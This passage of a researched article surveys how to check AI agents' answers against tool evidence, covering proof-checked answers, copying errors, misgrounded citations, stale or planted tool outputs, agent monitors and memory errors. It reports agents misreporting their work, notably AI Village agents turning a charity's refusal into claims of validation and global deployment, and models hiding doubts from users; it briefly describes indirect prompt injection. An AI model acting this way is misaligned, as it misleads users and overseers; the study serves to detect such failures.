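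| Tables with extreme changes | Sonnet | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Tables with subtle changes | Sonnet | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Tables with extreme changes | Haiku | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Tables with subtle changes | Haiku | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Original tables, goal written by the model | Sonnet | 101 of 120 | 114 of 120 |

In the first test, EG-VAR scored 100% and the comparison system 95%, but EG-VAR also received a goal for each question, a formal version prepared in advance that already specified the right columns and filters. One of the six questions the comparison system got wrong asked "which time" had the lowest magnitude. The comparison system gave a time of day, but the goal asked for a date. Ren acknowledges that part of the gap comes from the prepared goals rather than from proof checking.

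For the altered tables, Ren changed one or two cells to contradict what the model had learned in training. An answer counts as correct if it matches the altered table. One table gave Egypt's population as 12 and Yemen's as about 25 million. Sonnet looked up both figures and still answered all three times that Egypt had the larger population. Adding "according to the table below" to the question didn't change this. EG-VAR answered Yemen, because the solver could not have proved any other answer from the tool results.

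This is good evidence that a model can look up a figure and then disregard it, which a receipt alone would not reveal. But the gap of 80–90% against 100% appears only for Sonnet, whose errors with tools were limited to a few pairs such as Egypt and Yemen. Haiku always followed the table when it had tools. Egypt actually has more people than Yemen, so Sonnet's answer was true and EG-VAR's was false. The best reply would have reported the table's figure and said it looked wrong, but the test didn't allow that.

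In the last test, the model had to write the formal goal itself, as it would in normal use. Of Sonnet's 120 results, 101 matched the expected answer and eight were abstentions or failed attempts. The other 11 were marked Verified but didn't match. Ren attributes five of these to ambiguous questions, two to mistakes in the benchmark and four (3.3% of all questions) to errors in translating the question into a goal. In one of those four, the question was about the top five oil and gas companies, but the goal covered every oil and gas company in the table. Lean correctly verified the average for that larger group, 241.6, but the expected answer was 276.06.

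The comparison system, an ordinary agent with the same tools, gave only six answers that didn't match. By this measure, EG-VAR in normal use gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones. The comparison is a little unfair to EG-VAR, because Ren sorted its mismatches by cause but counted all six of the other system's as failures. EG-VAR also records how it interpreted each question, which makes such errors easier to find. Still, a user who sees "Verified" could easily think it means more than it does.

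Ren reports a lower translation error rate of 1.7% for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, but ran Opus on only the nine questions where Sonnet had made a translation error or failed to finish. Two errors remained, and the 1.7% assumes that Opus would have made none on the other 111 questions.

### Preparing each source

Someone has to write the lifts before EG-VAR can answer questions about a table. One table of country populations required 63. Most were routine, such as a rule that the sum of the population column is the total population of the countries selected.

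In the experiments, Claude Sonnet drafted the lifts and goals, GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and Lean checked that they were well formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults in each batch but didn't edit individual entries. So "audited" mainly means that a second model reviewed the lifts. This weakens the claim that the system doesn't rely on trust in a language model, because a mistake that both models missed would become an axiom.

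Ren argues that the work is worthwhile because an approved lift can serve every later question about the same source. This is plausible for a company's accounts or a government database that people query every day. But the main test had 120 questions about 120 different tables, so each table was prepared for only one question, and the results don't show how much work reuse would save. Ren also expects the work to shrink as more data comes with a formal description of its structure, which many databases and web services already provide.

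EG-VAR also misses some correct answers when a lift is missing. One question required the sum of the largest values in a column, and the table had no lift for that operation, so EG-VAR abstained. The comparison system used a related but different operation and happened to get the right number. A test that counts only correct answers would score the comparison system higher here, just as ordinary benchmarks give higher scores to models that guess. But EG-VAR did identify the goal it couldn't prove, so whoever maintains the table could decide whether to add the lift.

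## Whether the recorded evidence supports the claim

Suppose the revenue agent has a signed receipt for each of its two lookups and answers that revenue grew 12%. An accountant then points out that the column, headed "Quarterly total", holds bookings, the value of contracts customers signed that quarter. Revenue is what the company earned by delivering on contracts, and it can fall while bookings rise. Both figures are authentic and correct as bookings, but they don't support a claim about revenue.

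A receipt can't show that the model misinterpreted a column, because it records what the tool returned and not what the column means. The model can also miscopy the figures into its answer after the lookup, so that the recorded evidence no longer supports the answer.

### Values that change in copying

In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang measured copying errors in a commercial AI travel agent. The model received a list of flights from a tool and a fixed instruction to present it. It had no question to interpret, so any difference between the list and the answer arose in the copying. Hoang ran 50 queries in each of four set-ups. In three of them, the model retyped the data as a formatted table, as JSON (a standard data format) or through the provider's structured-output setting, and it corrupted 11–13% of the cells in each set-up. It changed times, shortened names and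 dropped rows without triggering an error message. A traveller will usually recognise a shortened name, but a wrong departure time could make them miss a flight.

In the fourth set-up, software sent the tool's data to the user's screen alongside the model's text. The model never retyped the data, so it couldn't introduce errors into it. The response time was 3.8 times shorter than with the formatted table. VeriGraph's "bind" step applies the same idea to single figures.

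Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, extended the test to whole conversations with the agent, which belongs to Hoang's company. In one version, the model had the full table in its context and answered each follow-up request, such as "only afternoon departures", by writing out a new table. In the other, the model only chose the settings for a filter program, which picked the rows and sent them to the screen. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the filter version got 92.3% of 339 turns completely right, compared with 45.7% for the version that wrote out each table.

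The retyping model also had to work out which rows to keep, so copying alone doesn't explain this gap. The scoring was also strict, giving zero to a table with one missing row. With partial credit, the scores were 98.2% and 82.7%. Hoang defends the strict score, arguing that a traveller never learns about a flight the model left out.

The size of the table mattered most. When Hoang gave the model only the first rows of a longer list, the retyping version got 83% of answers right with five rows and 6% with 100, while the filter version made no mistakes. Stronger models could handle longer tables. GPT-4o-mini failed before tables reached 10 rows, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed only at about 200, and the models of late 2026 can probably handle longer ones. But switching from Flash to Pro raised the retyping version's overall score only from 46% to 72%, at five times the cost per turn.

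Most of the filter version's remaining errors occurred because the model misunderstood the request and chose the wrong settings. Every row is then genuine, but the table doesn't show what the user asked for. Sending data directly to the user prevents the model from altering the values, but it doesn't ensure that they are the right ones or that the model's sentence next to the table is correct.

### Answers from memory after a lookup

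An agent can also run a lookup and then ignore the result, as Claude Sonnet did with the altered populations of Egypt and Yemen. Soni designed ToolFailBench to detect this. On questions that require a tool, the simulated tool returns a value different from the one a model is likely to remember, so the answer shows which value the model used.

Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the returned value on only 0.7% to 5.5% of these questions. The other two, both older Llama models, ignored it on 11.2% (70 billion parameters) and 30.4% (8 billion parameters). The smaller model skipped the tool on about a fifth of the questions, so it ignored roughly 38% of the values it received. It also called a tool on 98% of the control questions, which needed none. A log full of tool calls is therefore weak evidence that the answers depend on the results.

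The rate also varies by subject. Excluding the two Llama models, Soni reports a median of 12.24% for finance questions and 0.68% for cybersecurity questions. The finance questions asked for things like share prices and market values, for which the model has a plausible figure in memory. A simple program produced both rates by looking for the expected value in the answer. It can count a faithful paraphrase as an ignored result, so the finance rate is probably too high.

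If the table returns 230 and the agent writes "224, according to the table", the evidence is fabricated even though the lookup has a valid receipt.

A model that overrides its source is sometimes right, though. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave six models 1,294 questions, each with a document containing the answer, and then changed the answer in the document. GPT-4o, for example, answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 20 mg. It adopted the correct figure of 30 mg when the document gave it, and it also adopted a false figure of 45 mg. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to its own wrong answer of 20 mg.

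When the document was wrong and the model's memory was right, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the document was right and their memory was wrong, both stuck to their memory only about 4% of the time. The models were more likely to follow a document if they were unsure of their own answer or the document's figure was close to it. Rejecting figures far from their own answer is a reasonable way to catch absurd values, but it offers little protection against small errors. In the olanzapine example, it also led the model to reject 300 mg in favour of another wrong figure.

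FaithEval, another benchmark from 2024, measures only whether a model sticks to the text it receives. According to *aiXamine* (2025), FaithEval has 4,992 questions of three types. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the model should say so. If two documents disagree, it should report the conflict. If the text contradicts common knowledge, it should still follow the text. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that models often relied on common knowledge instead in this last type.

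*ClashEval* rewards the true answer and *FaithEval* rewards the answer in the text, but an agent can satisfy both by reporting the figure in the text and saying that it looks wrong.

### Real citations for claims they don't support

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) studied three AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters before deep-research agents became common. The tools search databases of real legal documents. In the paper, a citation is misgrounded if the source is real but doesn't support the claim, like the *Perconti* citation in the Delaware brief. Depending on the tool, 17% to 33% of answers to about 200 legal questions contained a false statement or a misgrounded citation. The study counts these two faults together, so it doesn't show how common misgrounded citations were alone.

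When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who doesn't exist, one of the tools, Lexis+ AI, returned a real case, apparently because the plaintiff's surname was Luther. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, whether or not the case was relevant.

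Deep-research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked whether each link in reports by 14 models opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 proprietary models, more than 94% of the links opened and more than 80% of the pages were relevant. However, the share that supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who opens a link and skims the page will therefore often trust the report too much.

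The share of supported claims also fell as the agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from two to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes models worse at keeping track of facts.

The scoring may explain part of this decline. The judge compares a claim with each cited page separately, so the sentence "revenue grew 12%" with links to the Q2 and Q3 reports could fail twice, because neither page contains both figures. An agent with more sources probably writes more sentences that combine them. The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the agent may not have meant it to cover.

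Other measurements give different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites accuracy scores from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) that range from 78% for OpenAI's deep-research agent to 94% for Claude with search, and a best score of 65% for citation quality on another benchmark. On *DeepResearch Bench*, Google's agent produced the most supported citations but was less accurate than Perplexity's. The percentages from different tests aren't comparable because each test has its own questions, judge and rule for deciding which claim a citation belongs to.

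In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for where these errors enter. Deep-research systems usually divide the work among several agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the material it had received, and sorted the errors into four types. The examples below apply these types to the revenue question.

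| Type of mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes give 200 and 224, and the agent writes that revenue grew 15% |
| Reliance on uncited input | The 224 has no citation in the notes, and the agent uses it anyway |
| Uncited output | The notes cite both figures, and the agent writes 12% with no citation |
| Insufficient citations | The agent writes 12% but cites only the Q2 report |

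Only the first type is a claim that the agent's material doesn't support. In the other three, the claim may be sound, but readers can't trace it to its sources. AI-Q is an Nvidia system that led a ranking of open-source research agents in May 2026. The orchestrator accounted for 84.7% of the errors in its final reports, and about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. So most of the orchestrator's errors were lost or incomplete citations.

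Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences checked, compared with 47% to 71% for the researcher agents, which combine material from several documents. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it extracts from the sources instead of the researcher agents' notes. This raised the share of claims with supporting citations by only 5%. The error rates are approximate, because the automatic labels matched human ones exactly on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

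### One source counted several times

Suppose the agent supports its Q3 figure with a press release, a news story and an analyst's note. If the story and the note both copied the figure from the press release, the agent has only one independent source. Each citation supports the claim, so checking them separately wouldn't reveal that they share a source.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEcho*, define two counts to distinguish these cases. P is the set of paths in an evidence graph that lead to a claim, and π(p) is the original source behind path p:

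N_path = |P| and N_prov = |{π(p) : p ∈ P}|

The press release example has three paths but only one source. To test whether models distinguish repeated sources from separate ones, Wang and colleagues wrote fictional claims with sources of equal weight. With one path to one source, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave a claim a probability of 87.5%. Five paths to the same source raised this to 95.0%, and five separate sources raised it to 95.4%, so the model treated repetition almost like independent confirmation. GPT-5-mini did better, as its estimate fell from 76.2% to 71.7% when the same source was repeated and rose to 79.6% with separate sources.

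In a second experiment, models explored the graph as agents and could take six steps. Adding duplicate paths made all four models spend more of their steps on evidence they had already seen. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 43% without information about shared origins. Labelling the origins didn't help, and neither did telling the model to count only distinct ones. But when software merged the duplicates in advance, accuracy rose to 83%.

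This is a good argument for recording provenance, because software can merge duplicates only if it knows where they came from. However, merging didn't help with real scientific claims, where the paper's comparisons imply that it lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points. Each claim in that test had a single source document, so the agent couldn't gain from saving steps for other sources. Outside a benchmark, the shared origin may also be missing from the record. For example, a log of the press release and the news story would show two tool calls to different websites.

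### Contrary evidence left out

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that penalised repeat visits. The trained agent made fewer repeat visits but also stopped earlier. When a claim had six sources, it read about a third of them, while the untrained model read more than four fifths.

An agent that has read one source for a claim and one against it can't tell from these two whether four more sources support the claim. It may report that the evidence is mixed, which fits what it has read but is correct only if there are no other sources or the rest are also evenly split.

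Magesh and colleagues give an example of a serious omission. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned. But the answer relied on that case's description of a legal standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A checker that compared the answer only with *Reynolds* might well accept it, because *Casey* was overruled in a later judgment that the answer doesn't mention.

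If the agent retrieved contrary evidence and left it out of its answer, the log will contain that evidence. Suppose the revenue agent finds that Q1 revenue was 260 but tells the user only that revenue is growing because it rose from 200 to 224. Software could list every lookup that the answer doesn't use, but most unused lookups are harmless, so someone would still have to decide which ones matter. If the agent never looked up Q1, the log won't contain the 260 figure, and only a separate search for evidence against the claim could find it.

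### Matching numbers

The test of support that needs the least computation checks whether the numbers in the answer appear in the tool results. Gurram included this test in a program that monitors agents as they run. The program withholds an answer if any number in it is missing from the tool results, or if the agent makes two failed tool calls. The monitoring takes about seven millionths of a second per run.

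With GPT-4o-mini, the number rule withheld 62 answers, but the model had got only about 15 of those tasks wrong in a separate run without the monitor (a precision of 0.24). Withholding answers at random would have been more precise, since the model was wrong on 56% of all tasks. One reason for the low precision was that the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as data. It would also withhold the correct answer of 12% in the original revenue example, since no tool returned that number.

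With the whole monitor, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, mostly because the monitor withheld a third of all answers. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing which answers to withhold. That advantage disappeared when Gurram rescored the runs with a stricter test of correctness. Of the 186 withheld answers, 100 corresponded to wrong answers in the run without the monitor, compared with an expected 130 if answers had been withheld at random.

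Recalculating derived figures removes one weakness of this rule. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested recalculates them from the rows the agent retrieved, so it could confirm the 12%. It would also confirm the bookings answer, because both figures are in the log and the arithmetic is right.

### Model judges and hybrid checks

A language model acting as a judge could in principle use the column's description to detect that the column isn't about revenue, but such judges are inconsistent. Gurram compared 17 combinations of judge and prompt with the majority view of three people on 100 runs. Agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Changing the prompt alone could shift a judge's score by more than 0.2.

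The people weren't a reliable standard either. Like the model judges, they saw a description of each task but not what the tools should have returned, so they could judge only whether an answer was plausible. Gurram also scored the runs with a program that had the expected tool results. Its verdict differed from the human majority's in 18 cases, and the tool data supported the program in 16 of them and the people in none.

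Hybrid systems therefore make the judge work from specific pieces of evidence. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe Sauron, which grades an agent's work against a list of criteria:

1. A model searches the log and the files the agent left behind, and proposes claims about them, each with the exact location of its evidence.
2. Software fetches the content at that location and rejects the claim if it can't.
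3. For an exact claim, such as a stored savings goal of $20,000, software compares the values.
4. For a claim that needs interpretation, a separate model sees only the claim and the passage, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it.
5. The system accepts a verdict on a criterion only if the verified claims support it.

In one example, an agent told the user that it had updated a spending report. Sauron found that the report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, while the account data the agent had retrieved totaled $1,832.48.

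The researchers tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria from 100 tasks that people had already graded. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.96 for finding unmet criteria. The best competing system scored 0.92, and a judge that read only the agent's reply scored 0.65. When the researchers planted errors in other runs, Sauron detected 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Sauron cost about $3 per task.

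These are strong results, but Sauron gets its criteria in advance. One criterion was that the saved Amazon total should match the account data, which specifies what to compare. To catch the bookings error, a criterion would have to require evidence that the column contains revenue, and anyone who thought to write that would probably have checked the column already. The isolated judge could also miss the error if it receives only the cell containing 224.

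Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, address this by having models work out what needs checking. One model extracts the agent's claims, and another lists conditions φ₁ to φₙ that should together establish a claim c. A third model, the critic, then tries to describe a situation s in which every condition holds but the claim is false:

s ⊨ φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, but s ⊭ c

Suppose the claim is that revenue grew 12%, and the conditions are that the cells contain 200 and 224 and the arithmetic is right. The critic might describe a company whose column holds bookings rather than revenue. The system would then add a condition that the column must hold revenue, and look for a description of the table. If none is available, the claim gets "partial" at best. Ordinary code combines the results of the checks, so no model can award a pass directly. The conditions for the final result come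 from the user's task, not the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't quietly lower the standard.

But the critic is also a model, and it may overlook bookings. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a missed requirement can lead to a wrong certificate.

In a test, the system chose the best of five attempts at each of 89 computer tasks. It was credited with 80 successes, compared with 74 for a system that used the same model to score the attempts. A task counted as a success if any of the attempts tied for first place was correct. This rule favours a system with a few coarse grades, which will produce more ties than one with numerical scores. The tasks involved getting a computer into a required state, so the results don't show how well the method judges factual claims in a report.

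### Claims no tool can express

Before a tool can check a claim automatically, a person or a model must turn the claim into something the tool can run. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish between the author's claim, the artefact that the tool runs (such as a script or a formal statement) and the tool's verdict. In the bookings example, the artefact is a calculation on two cells. The verdict of 12% is correct for that calculation, but the calculation doesn't match the claim. EG-VAR's translation errors were also mismatches between claim and artefact.

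Eigner and colleagues cite a proof by Bastounis and others that no algorithm can always tell whether a formal translation is faithful to a mathematical text. The proof concerns the worst case, so software may still do well on ordinary sentences.

Agreement among several model judges doesn't prove that the recorded evidence supports a claim, because they may all misread the claim in the same way. For example, three judges may all wrongly take "Quarterly total" to mean revenue.

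For some claims, no artefact is adequate evidence. "The company is in good health" depends on a standard of health that someone has to choose. For "revenue grew because of the new product", a statistics package can estimate the product's effect under a given model of the market, but it can't confirm that the model is right. Nor can any tool establish that nothing contradicts a claim; it can only report that a particular search found no contradiction.

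A system that demands a tool result for every claim may push agents to replace claims they can't check with ones they can, for example by answering a question about the company's health with a growth figure. To prevent this, Eigner and colleagues fix the list of claims before any tool runs and require a person's approval for later changes. They also test whether a check depends on the evidence by changing one item of evidence and rerunning the check. If the agent still reports 12% growth after someone changes the 224 in the table to 150, it didn't get the figure from the table.

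When a claim could be true on one reading and false on another, their method checks each reading separately. "Sales grew 12%" would become one claim about bookings, which the table supports, and another about revenue, which stays undecided until someone finds the revenue figures.

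## Wrong, outdated and malicious tool outputs

A claim can match a tool's output and still be wrong, because the output may be false or irrelevant. The revenue agent may ask for the third quarter of the wrong year and get the correct figure for that year. The tool may read a copy of the table that predates a revision. The tool may be a language model that gets a number wrong when it summarises the accounts. Or someone may have planted a false figure where the agent will find it. In all four cases, the harness would log a successful call and could sign a valid receipt for it.

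### The right answer to the wrong query

Gurram tested the first problem by changing one argument of an agent's first tool call after the model had written it, for instance by replacing London with Manchester. The new value was valid, so the tool ran normally and returned a correct result for the wrong city. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model.

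Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the error rate for final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the 516 tasks that the models got right without the change, they got 286 (55%) wrong with it. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This larger increase isn't a causal estimate, because Gurram selected those pairs by what happened after the change. But the overall average includes many runs in which the change could have no effect. Gemini-2.0-Flash, for example, seldom ran a tool in this harness, so its error rate stayed at about 95%, and it would rank as the most robust of the seven models if only the increase in errors were measured.

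The usual safeguards barely detected the problem. The part of Gurram's monitor that reacts to failed calls stopped 3.2% of the altered runs, compared with 3.5% of the same tasks without the change. A panel of three model judges found only a 2.5-point rise in errors. Gurram suggests comparing the arguments of each executed call with the user's request. This is easy when the user names a city, but harder when the agent has to work out the argument, such as which quarter is the latest.

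### When agents recover

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* seems to show the opposite. It took successful ReAct runs on HotpotQA, replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 altered runs with three models, 87.5% of the judged runs still ended in the correct answer. In 54.8%, the agent reached the correct answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence but usually did not notice fluent false evidence.

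Gurram also altered only the first call, so agents in both studies could have recovered by using their tools again. The main difference is probably in the tasks. A HotpotQA question requires at least two passages, so the agent keeps searching and getting correct evidence. A question about the weather in London can be answered after one call, so the agent has no particular reason to make another. HotpotQA answers also come from Wikipedia, which models are trained on, while the simulated weather and invented patients can't have been in any model's training data.

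Scoring explains less of the gap. Gurram counted a run as wrong if the agent never made the correct call, even if its answer was right, but only about 22 of the 286 newly wrong runs were counted wrong for that reason alone. The choice of model also matters. In the HotpotQA study, GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) varied how long the false evidence lasted while keeping the agent and the questions the same. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's scores on HotpotQA, out of 100, for how closely its answers matched the wording of the reference answers.

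| What the search tool returned | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence | 44.8 |
| One wrong page, then correct evidence | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Wrong pages on a related topic, every time | 9.5 |
| Off-target paragraphs, every time | 4.7 |

One early error did the agent little harm, but persistent false evidence was worse than none, which supports the explanation that recovery depends on correct evidence arriving later. But the agent didn't necessarily believe what it read, even when it scored lowest. GPT-4o scored 2.8 with off-target paragraphs and used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so it may often have run out of steps while looking for something better.

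Zhang and colleagues also tried accepting a result only if repeated queries gave consistent answers. This helped Qwen2.5-7B somewhat but hurt Llama-3.1-8B, because a model that rejected the evidence had only its memory to rely on. A tool-grounded system would abstain at that point, which is safer.

### Outdated copies

An agent that appears to read a live web page may be reading a stored copy. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up their own websites, changed the pages, and asked commercial AI search services about them. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's services gave outdated answers for a day or more. All three largely ignored the websites' instructions about how long a copy may be reused.

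The researchers also asked for public counters that only go up, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain, so they could tell how old the data in each answer was. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's eight hours and Anthropic's eleven. If a page was down when Anthropic's service first tried it, the service kept reporting it as broken for up to 11 hours after it was repaired.

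A record of the fetch wouldn't necessarily expose this. After OpenAI's service fetched an updated page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still gave the old content. Even a receipt signed by the website, as in Figuera's protocol, would show only that the fetch took place. The time the service made the copy is more useful, and Anthropic's fetch tool returns it to developers. A harness could store that time with the evidence and reject copies that are too old for the question.

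### Tools that are language models

Many agents delegate reading to another model, which returns a summary. The harness then records the summary as a tool output, even though a model wrote it and may have invented part of it.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a summarising sub-agent and altered one main claim in each summary. For example, they changed one summary to state that the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, used convolution instead of attention. They also altered web search results and the output of a program that did arithmetic. The second column of figures covers only items that the model could answer correctly without the tool.

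| Altered tool | Agent repeated the false content | Same, where the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic program | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of this trust is reasonable. If search results name a new German chancellor, a model whose training ended last year should usually believe them. Several models also followed a false result about the first animal to orbit the Earth, which is harder to defend because all 14 had answered "Laika" without a tool. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, still repeated about half of the plausible false search results.

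The agents' reasoning sometimes contained doubts that their answers left out. When two Qwen models repeated a wrong arithmetic result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and usually contained the correct value. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content warned the user. A harness could usefully check the logged reasoning for these doubts.

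Agents do better when they can examine the original material. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that used image-analysis tools and could also see the image. When a tool was wrong and the agent's initial answer was right, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 13.9% of cases (43 of 309). The tool errors were also natural rather than written by researchers to be plausible, so the comparison with Yang and colleagues is loose. Still, a sub-agent that returns the relevant passages with its summary would at least let the main agent check the summary against them.

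### Figures that make a question look answerable

False data can also lead an agent to answer when it should decline. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether assets such as Bitcoin would close higher on a future date. A model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can know.

The models answered 24.5% of the time when given a short panel with the price and a few basic figures (Aggarwal sometimes calls this "no panel"). A full panel of real market indicators raised this to 37.6%. Aggarwal then kept the asset's name but replaced every other figure with data from a different date, adjusted to be consistent with each other. The models answered 36.8% of the time with this false panel, so it raised the answer rate almost as much as the real one.

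The effect varied widely between models. Three Claude models produced most of the average effect, answering 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with either full panel. Four models never answered and three nearly always did. A probability close to 50% also counted as an answer, so answering was not necessarily reckless. In a related experiment, the models answered 54.0% of the time with a full panel, but gave a probability at least 15 points from 50% only 7.5% of the time.

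A provenance check would reject the invented panel but accept the real one, even though the real one supports a forecast no better. An instruction to decide first whether anyone could know the answer did help. In the related experiment, it reduced the answer rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, with no measurable loss on questions that the data did answer.

### How a false item persists

An error in one answer may affect only that answer. But if the agent saves the error to memory or sends it to another agent, later work can build on it.

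The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from several developers, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the agents' attempt to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied, and two of its representatives separately turned the agents down.

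Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails. In one version, a senior director tested the tool, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted it. Opus 4.1 had correctly interpreted the rejection it received, but eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Its memory file, which the software included in every prompt, contained both the rejection and the claim of social proof.

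Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. The original evidence was genuine, since Heifer did send the emails. The error began with an unsupported inference, which the other agents then received as information from a colleague.

A tool-grounded system could make the same mistake. If an agent reads its memory or the group chat through a tool call, the runtime may record the text as a new observation. The system's records would then trace the statement "Heifer validated the tool" back to raw data, even though a model wrote it. To prevent this, the harness has to store a model's statements as claims and keep them marked as claims when an agent reads them back.

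Saved notes can also lose the warning that some data is fake. Tekofsky reports that OpenAI's o3 often made up placeholder data, such as an account name, and later treated it as real, probably because the software had compressed its memory.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends in *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* that developers compare a statement with its source before saving it. If they find a fabrication later, AWS recommends that they flag everything the agent saved in that session and notify any agent that may have read it. Comparing the claim of validation with Heifer's emails could have caught the error at the start, when it would have been easiest to correct.

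### Memory that records its reasons

A memory can also be true when the agent saves it and become false later. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short memories, each linked to its source. One was a warning against reusing a discount that had hurt customer retention, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. The agents could check two of the six sources before choosing what to do.

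In the main run, agents checked the source of the warning in only about a fifth of episodes. When the warning was out of date, 116 of 150 decisions (77%) still followed it, although the link to its source was correct and would have led to the newer record. When Nakayashiki made the software use one of the two checks on the warning, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. That remedy requires knowing in advance which memory matters, but in a further test, an instruction to check memories that limit an action being considered worked about as well.

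Sometimes newer information makes an agent's memory wrong without mentioning the thing the agent remembers. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a software library that passed a security check. The library uses a model, and the model's signature depends on a key. Weeks later, someone reports that the key is no longer valid, without mentioning the library. The agent's note that the library passed is now wrong, but a search for the library's name won't find the report.

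Their system, Tether, saves what each result depends on. An item v passes only if its own check still stands and everything it depends on, u₁ to uₙ, also passes:

pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ)

Before showing a saved pass to the agent, software follows these links through the whole memory. If any linked item has failed or has a newer version, the software shows the result as unsettled, and the agent can run the check again. In simulated histories, an agent with an ordinary memory of facts published 62% of the items that should have failed because of something they depended on. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them and used 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

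These figures come from conversations where users stated the dependencies along with the results. When users gave them in separate sessions, Tether's failure rate rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%, because a language model has to notice and record each dependency. An evidence graph already records many of these links. If the company revised Q3 revenue from 224 to 230, software could use the graph to withdraw both the 12% growth figure and the conclusion that growth beat the 10% target. That conclusion would still be true, since growth would now be 15%, but rechecking it takes little work.

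Another approach stores a quality judgment with each memory. In Wang, Dong and colleagues' *MemGuard* (2026), a model scores each completed task for success, consistency with the evidence and other qualities. The score, the confidence and the date stay attached to any lesson the agent saves, and affect whether the software later retrieves, merges or archives it. In all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, this worked better than using the scores only to decide what to save. But the benchmarks measured task completion, so they don't show how many of the saved statements were true.

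### Planted content

Attackers can put false statements in documents that an agent is likely to retrieve, or add instructions that the agent may follow as if they came from its user. The second attack is called indirect prompt injection. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also describes attackers who surround an agent with invented references that appear to confirm one another. The paper argues that developers test agents for performance but not for scepticism.

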